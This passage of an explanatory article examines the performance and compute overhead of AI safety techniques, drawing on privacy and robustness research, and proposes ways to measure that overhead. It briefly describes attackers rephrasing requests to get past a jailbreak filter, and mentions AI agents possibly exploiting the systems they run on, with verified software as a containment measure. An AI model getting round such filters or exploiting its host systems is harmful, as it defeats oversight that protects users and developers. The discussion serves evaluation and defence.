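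Greater width has a harmful effect in private training because the strongest component of the noise grows relative to the gradient in wider layers. If Young's theory is right, width affects the two kinds of overhead for unrelated reasons, so measuring one reveals little about the other.

#### Assumptions and a proposed test

The theory describes small changes to a model in which safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions. It assumes that the directions of unrelated capabilities are random, although real models learn structured ones. It also takes the safety direction as given, so it doesn't show whether moving a model in that direction makes it safe in the intended sense. It considers the average effect over many inputs, and Young expects safety against attackers to have a higher overhead than the theory describes.

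Several earlier results fit the theory, including the large loss of reasoning ability in *Safety Tax*. Young does not present them as evidence, because they would fit any theory in which the trade-off can vary smoothly from none to complete. A real test would measure the tax rate for each task across a family of models with different widths. It would indicate accidental overlap if the rate kept falling as width increased, or a link that scale cannot remove if the rate levelled off. Young leaves this experiment to future work.

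*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) also argues that width matters, but it does not test the theory. It reports a negative correlation that looks like an alignment tax in five families of open models. Dividing the benchmark scores by model width makes the correlation positive in all five families. In Pythia, it changes from −0.989 to +0.963. The paper concludes that the tax is an artefact of ignoring width.

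Dividing both scores by the same number can produce this result on its own. Suppose width doubles twice, and one score rises from 60 to 62 to 64 while the other falls from 40 to 38 to 36. Dividing by relative width (1, 2 and 4) turns the first into 60, 31 and 16, and the second into 40, 19 and 9. The adjusted scores fall together even though the original ones moved in opposite directions.

#### Trends that change direction

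Alignment overhead might also rise and then fall. *Safety tax functions*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that some technical problems have solutions, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, that add almost no overhead once someone has found them. It suggests that the need for spending on AI safety will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If this conjecture is right, extrapolating even an accurate trend from today's models would miss the peak.

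A trend in small models can also mislead even if it doesn't reverse in larger ones. Canale notes that when a quantity is the sum of several power laws, a single power law fitted to small models will underestimate it for large ones, because the fastest-growing part is still too small at those sizes to affect the fit. In Canale's own theoretical model, each correction for a failure uses up some of an AI model's capability. But developers largely retrain larger models, so the loss from past corrections need not carry over from one size to the next.

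### Whether AI labour makes guarantees cheaper

Proving things about software used to take so much expert work that it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs guarantee that each program will finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

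Language models are well suited to writing these proofs because a small, trusted program can check each one. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025) made this point in *Prediction*, where he forecast that AI would make such proofs common.

Making proofs easier would do little to reduce the performance loss and extra computation of private and robust training, because hardly any of either comes from proving. Researchers have already proved that DP-SGD is private, and the proof covers every model trained with it. VaultGemma performs worse than ordinary models mainly because of the noise added during its training. Randomized smoothing also relies on a general theorem, and its 100,000 runs per image serve only to estimate a vote. In both cases, the developer loses performance by giving the model a property it would otherwise lack.

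A software library usually has, or nearly has, the property to be proved. Once someone has fixed any bugs, a proof that the library cannot crash need not make it slower or less useful. AI-written proofs therefore reduce development costs, but they reduce the loss in performance only where existing proofs are loose. Better accounting did this for private training by giving stronger guarantees for the same training runs, but modern accounting leaves little room for another such gain.

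AI systems could still reduce the loss in performance by inventing better training methods. In its essay, FAR.AI expects automated research to make work on robustness cheaper, but adds that attackers will be able to automate their research too.

#### Proving the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal mathematics: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from a condition that can never hold, so a checker would accept a proof of the false statement.

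In one test, leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching what the code did. Engineers can check a description of software by running the program and comparing the two, but a formal description of what people want from an AI system would be much harder to check.

The nearest benefit for AI safety is probably in the ordinary software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and that coding agents could make it practical to prove many of those systems secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a British government agency's plan to fund tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce verified software and other artefacts. Such software could help contain a model without retraining it, and so without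 lowering its benchmark scores, but it would not align the model's own goals.

### Which lessons carry over

A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about harm and helpfulness, so pretraining helps with alignment for much the same reason that it helps with privacy. The benefit is limited to what the pretraining data cover. A model that can identify today's harmful requests may still be unable to assess research that people cannot evaluate.

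| Lesson from privacy or robustness | Ruling for alignment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early measurements overstate the cost that remains after better methods | Transfers | Newer safety recipes have also removed much of the early loss |
| Starting from a pretrained model reduces the cost | Transfers | The model already has much of the relevant knowledge |
| Average scores can hide large losses | Transfers | Mathematics scores can stay level while refusals of harmless requests rise |
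| A proof costs more performance than passing a test | Transfers only for worst-case requirements | Good average behaviour does not need a proof |
| Robustness can require much more training data | Transfers only for worst-case requirements | A few examples can change average behaviour, but attackers look for cases they miss |
| The loss is tens of points, or about five years of progress | Does not transfer | These figures depend on a particular guarantee, dataset and method |
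| Extra compute stops helping when ε and the number of people are fixed | Does not transfer | Alignment training has no privacy budget |
| The best model for a given amount of compute is much smaller | Does not transfer | Alignment training does not need huge batches to average out privacy noise |

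## How to estimate the overhead of an alignment technique

Developers cannot use the accuracy losses from private and robust training to predict how much an alignment technique will reduce performance, so they have to measure the technique's overhead directly. Researchers in both fields have made many mistakes in measuring these losses, and a few rules would prevent the same mistakes in alignment.

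### State the requirement and report a curve

An overhead figure needs to be reported with the strength of the requirement the technique met. In private training, that means ε, δ and the unit of data the guarantee protects. For an alignment technique, it could be the share of harmful requests on which a named attack succeeds and the number of attempts the attacker gets. Otherwise, two developers who each report a two-point loss may have achieved very different levels of safety.

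Most techniques also have settings that trade performance against safety, and reporting only one setting can make the wrong technique look better. Researchers in certified training usually report only one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* instead gave each method 300 trials with different settings on each benchmark. It dropped every result that another setting beat on both clean and certified accuracy, leaving a curve of the best available trade-offs, called a Pareto front. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the method SABR generally had the highest clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy. Neither is better overall, so a developer's choice between them depends on how much certified accuracy the application needs.

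### Tune both models equally

A new requirement changes which training settings work best, so reusing the ordinary model's settings can make the overhead look too large. McKenna and colleagues found that choosing better settings for private training cut compute a hundredfold.

The unaligned baseline needs as much tuning as the aligned model. If a developer spends weeks tuning the aligned model and none on the baseline, the overhead will look too small and could even come out negative. In research on certified training, older methods were tuned less than the newer ones they were compared with. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that tuned all methods systematically, found a much smaller advantage for recent methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* later raised the clean accuracy of one older method by nearly 6% at the 2/255 limit. At 8/255, the older methods were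 about as good as the newer ones, so much of the apparent progress there had come from uneven tuning.

Developers should tune settings on different test questions from the ones they use to measure the final result. Researchers in certified training commonly tune on the test set. When one study tuned on separate images instead, every curve got worse. Part of the drop may have come from training on a fifth less data, because the separate images were taken from the training set.

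The development cost should also include the compute used for tuning. Verifying the best SABR and MTL-IBP networks for one benchmark took 1,585 and 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 227 and 208 hours without changing the curves, so a shorter test may be enough to compare techniques.

### Compare at equal total compute and data

The baseline should get the same total compute and data as the aligned or robust model, including what went into pretraining. When alignment training starts from a pretrained model that the developer would have built anyway, pretraining counts equally for both models. But in denoised smoothing, only the robust system needs the diffusion model that removes noise from the images, so the compute and images used to train that diffusion model count as overhead unless the baseline gets equivalent resources.

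A technique's percentage overhead also depends on the total it is measured against. A technique that doubled the length of InstructGPT's final training run would have an overhead of 100% relative to that run but only 1.6% relative to all training.

The baseline should be the best current unconstrained model, because progress relative to an old one can be misleading. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the training efficiency of one projected series of language models against two baselines. The series' efficiency advantage grew by about 63% a year over LSTMs, an older kind of network, but stayed constant at a factor of two over standard transformers. Similarly, an aligned model could improve every year relative to a fixed baseline without getting closer to the models it competes with.

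### Report each task and group separately

An average can hide a severe loss in a small part of a test. If 2% of the questions are in one language and accuracy on them falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. The test also needs enough questions from each group to detect such a loss. With 100 questions in a group, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ten points either way.

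### Design attacks against the technique itself

A defence without a proof of robustness can appear to have low overhead because it was tested against weak attacks. For example, a filter that blocks the wording of known jailbreaks might lower a benchmark score by 0.2 points and reduce the success rate of standard attacks from 80% to 5%. If someone who knows how the filter works can rephrase the requests and succeed 60% of the time, the developer has given up 0.2 points for a much smaller gain in safety than the standard attacks suggested. The overhead of reducing the success rate of these informed attacks to 5% is still unknown.

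The people testing a technique therefore need to know how it works and have time to design attacks against it. Their success rate is still a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, so they should also report how much effort they put in.

### Separate one-off costs from costs per query

Research, data collection and training are one-off costs, while a classifier that checks every answer adds a cost to each query. If the one-off cost is F, the extra cost per query is v, and users make n queries, then

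average overhead per query = F/n + v

A one-off cost of $10 million adds one cent per query over a billion queries and a hundredth of a cent over 100 billion.

Developers can sometimes replace extra compute on every answer with a single round of extra training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of eight language models with 300 million parameters each, which takes eight times the compute of one model for every answer. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate the group. The new model kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model and needed no extra compute per answer. A developer could try the same with a safety technique that runs a model several times, but would have to test the new model's safety again.

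Some one-off costs do not belong to any particular product. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that the cost of finding an alignment method that works for all future systems should not count towards today's models, because aligning today's models does not require such a method.

### When compute cannot close the gap

A compute multiplier exists for a given score only if the constrained model can reach that score. If an unaligned model scores 90% on a test and the aligned version levels off at 85%, no amount of compute will bring the aligned version to 90%, though the multiplier for reaching 80% may still be small.

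For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute rather than a single number, and note that it may be undefined where a method has stopped improving. Even where it is defined, it can change a lot. In their experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a related problem with "effective compute", which combines better algorithms and more computing power into one number. This number does not show whether an algorithm helps more at large or small scales, or whether it gives AI new abilities or only reduces the compute needed for existing ones.

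When the constrained model levels off below the baseline, a developer can report its ceiling or the extra data needed to match the baseline. Kim and colleagues used both measures to compare ways of training ordinary language models on only 200 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes and fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + E

where N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. With good tuning, E was 3.43 for a single model. Averaging ever more models of a fixed size would lower the limit to 3.27, and making those models larger as well would lower it further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that last result, even with unlimited compute.

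The saturation points that McKenna and colleagues calculated allow a similar conversion for privacy. Interpolating between them suggests that if a developer with data from ten million people strengthened the guarantee from ε = 4 to ε = 1, it would need data from about 42 million people, roughly four times as many, to reach the same loss.

Poorly chosen training settings can also make performance appear to hit a ceiling. With standard settings, Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter model. When they increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual strength, loss kept falling as models grew. A developer should therefore retune the constrained model before concluding that a gap is permanent.

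### Why overheads do not simply add up

A deployed model usually has to meet several requirements at once, and adding up overheads measured separately can give the wrong total even when the techniques do not interfere with each other. If two techniques each multiply all the compute by 1.5, together they multiply it by 2.25. That is an overhead of 125%, while adding the two overheads of 50% gives only 100%.

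Multiplying separately measured effects can also give the wrong total. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to training efficiency one at a time, and the product of the gains was 21.7. The gain from all the improvements together was only 7.9. This shows that the effect of one change to training can depend on the others, although these changes were not safety requirements.

Training a model to be private can increase the overhead of making it robust, and vice versa. In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) trained a small network in four ways to recognise handwritten digits and measured its accuracy on clean images.

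| Training | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03 | – |
| Adversarial | 99.20 | +0.17 |
| Private (ε = 3.8) | 96.10 | −2.93 |
| Adversarial and private | 94.43 | −4.60 |

The separate changes from privacy and robustness add up to a loss of 2.76 points, but the combined loss was 4.60. The paper's theory of a simpler classification problem gives little reason to expect this gap, because privacy and robustness contribute almost independently to its upper bound on the loss.

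#### A case where two requirements need much more data

*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that training a classifier to be both private and robust can take far more data than achieving either alone, when the classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. The examples have d dimensions and a length of at most 1, and at least one such boundary is a distance of γ or more from every example.

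Learning privately takes about 1/γ² examples, and so does learning to resist perturbations of up to 0.9γ. Doing both takes about √d/γ examples, or about d if δ must be zero. With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, each requirement alone takes about 100 examples, and both together take about 1,000, or 10,000 if δ is zero. The proof that 1,000 are necessary covers only algorithms that produce a flat boundary, while the proof for δ = 0 covers every algorithm.

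The proof for δ = 0 constructs a set of tasks so different that no single classifier can robustly solve two of them. The number of tasks grows exponentially with d, so the algorithm's output must depend strongly on its data to be right for each task. Privacy limits this dependence, because replacing all n examples can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(nε). The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to d/ε.

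Robustness alone does not always require this much more data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, for the hardest possible data, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues found a much larger increase because their task needed only one example without robustness.

Better methods can also reduce the combined loss. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) found that private training alone gives poor certified robustness, but that adding a few noisy copies of the training examples gives both strong privacy and certified robustness. The copies need little compute and use no extra privacy budget.

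#### When techniques undo each other

A second technique can also weaken the protection the first provides. According to *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such interactions, adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks and less fair.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) predicts a conflict when a later defence overrides an earlier one or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Private training reduces memorization, so it can weaken watermarks that help an owner recognise a stolen model by the unusual training examples it has memorized. Private training also limits the damage from malicious training examples, which provides some of the protection of a separate defence. The paper's method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on conflicting and compatible pairs) of 90% on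 eight known combinations and 86% on 30 new ones. But it predicts only whether the protections still work, not how much accuracy the model loses.

The order in which developers apply techniques also matters. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of methods that correct facts in a model, remove hazardous knowledge or compress the model. Pruning, a compression method that sets some parameters to zero, often erased corrections much faster when it came after them than when it came before. Scores on a general knowledge test were poor predictors of whether two methods worked well together. A developer who measures a model's safety before compressing it could therefore deploy a model that is less safe than the one measured.

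A developer can measure overhead reliably only by testing the complete system in the form that people will use. Testing every combination of five techniques would take 32 versions of the model. The developer can instead test seven: one with none of the techniques, one with all five, and five that each leave out a different technique. These tests give the total overhead and show how much performance the developer would regain by dropping any one technique.

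### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory trains language models with one, two and four billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the size quadruples the compute. It then tests a safety technique at two strengths. Specially designed attacks succeed on 10% of harmful requests at the weak setting and on 1% at the strong setting.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on a benchmark. "Copied" means the laboratory reused the ordinary model's training settings, and "retuned" means it searched for better ones.

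| Version | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | Compute multiplier at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 1 |
| Weak, copied | 44.0 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 2.0 |
| Weak, retuned | 40.8 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 1.13 |
| Strong, copied | 55.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 | about 160 |
| Strong, retuned | 44.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 3.1 |

The multipliers come from fitted curves. For the strong, retuned version, each doubling in size reduces errors by about 17%. To match the ordinary four-billion-parameter model, this version would have to be about 0.81 doublings larger. Since each doubling takes four times the compute, the multiplier is 4^0.81, or about 3.1.

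Three people could honestly report very different overheads for the four-billion-parameter model. One might retune the weak version and report a loss of half a point and a compute overhead of 13%. Another might use the strong version with copied settings and report a loss of 16.4 points and an overhead of about 16,000%. A third might retune the strong version and report a loss of 4.4 points and an overhead of 210%. The 16,000% figure is the least reliable because it assumes the fitted curve continues to about 50 billion parameters.

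#### Predicting a model a hundred times larger

The laboratory now wants to know the overhead of the strong, retuned version at 400 billion parameters. Its loss was 4.0, 4.0 and 4.4 points at the three sizes, which looks almost constant. But at least two simple formulas fit its error rates. If k is the number of doublings from one billion parameters, they are

power law: error = 43.9 × 0.826^k

curve with a floor: error = 12 + 32 × 0.75^k

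The curve with a floor matches all three results exactly, and the power law comes within about a quarter of a point of each. The exact match is weak evidence for a floor, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three results. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, each result also has a margin of error of about three points.

At 400 billion parameters, the ordinary model's trend gives an error rate of 5.8%. The power law predicts 8.4% for the safe model, which is 2.6 points higher and corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 14. The curve with a floor predicts 14.7%, which is 8.9 points higher. There is no finite compute multiplier on that curve, because the safe model's error rate never falls below 12%, which ordinary models pass at about 42 billion parameters.

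Real extrapolations can be just as sensitive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to 29 million parameters, and their curves fitted the results closely. They then extrapolated to tens of thousands of times more compute and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. When they changed the difference between two of the fitted exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

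The invented laboratory could learn more by training a model with 16 billion parameters, which would take 16 times the compute of its largest model so far. The power law predicts an error rate of 20.4% at that size, and the curve with a floor predicts 22.1%. The laboratory could not reliably distinguish between these rates with a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but it probably could with one of 10,000.
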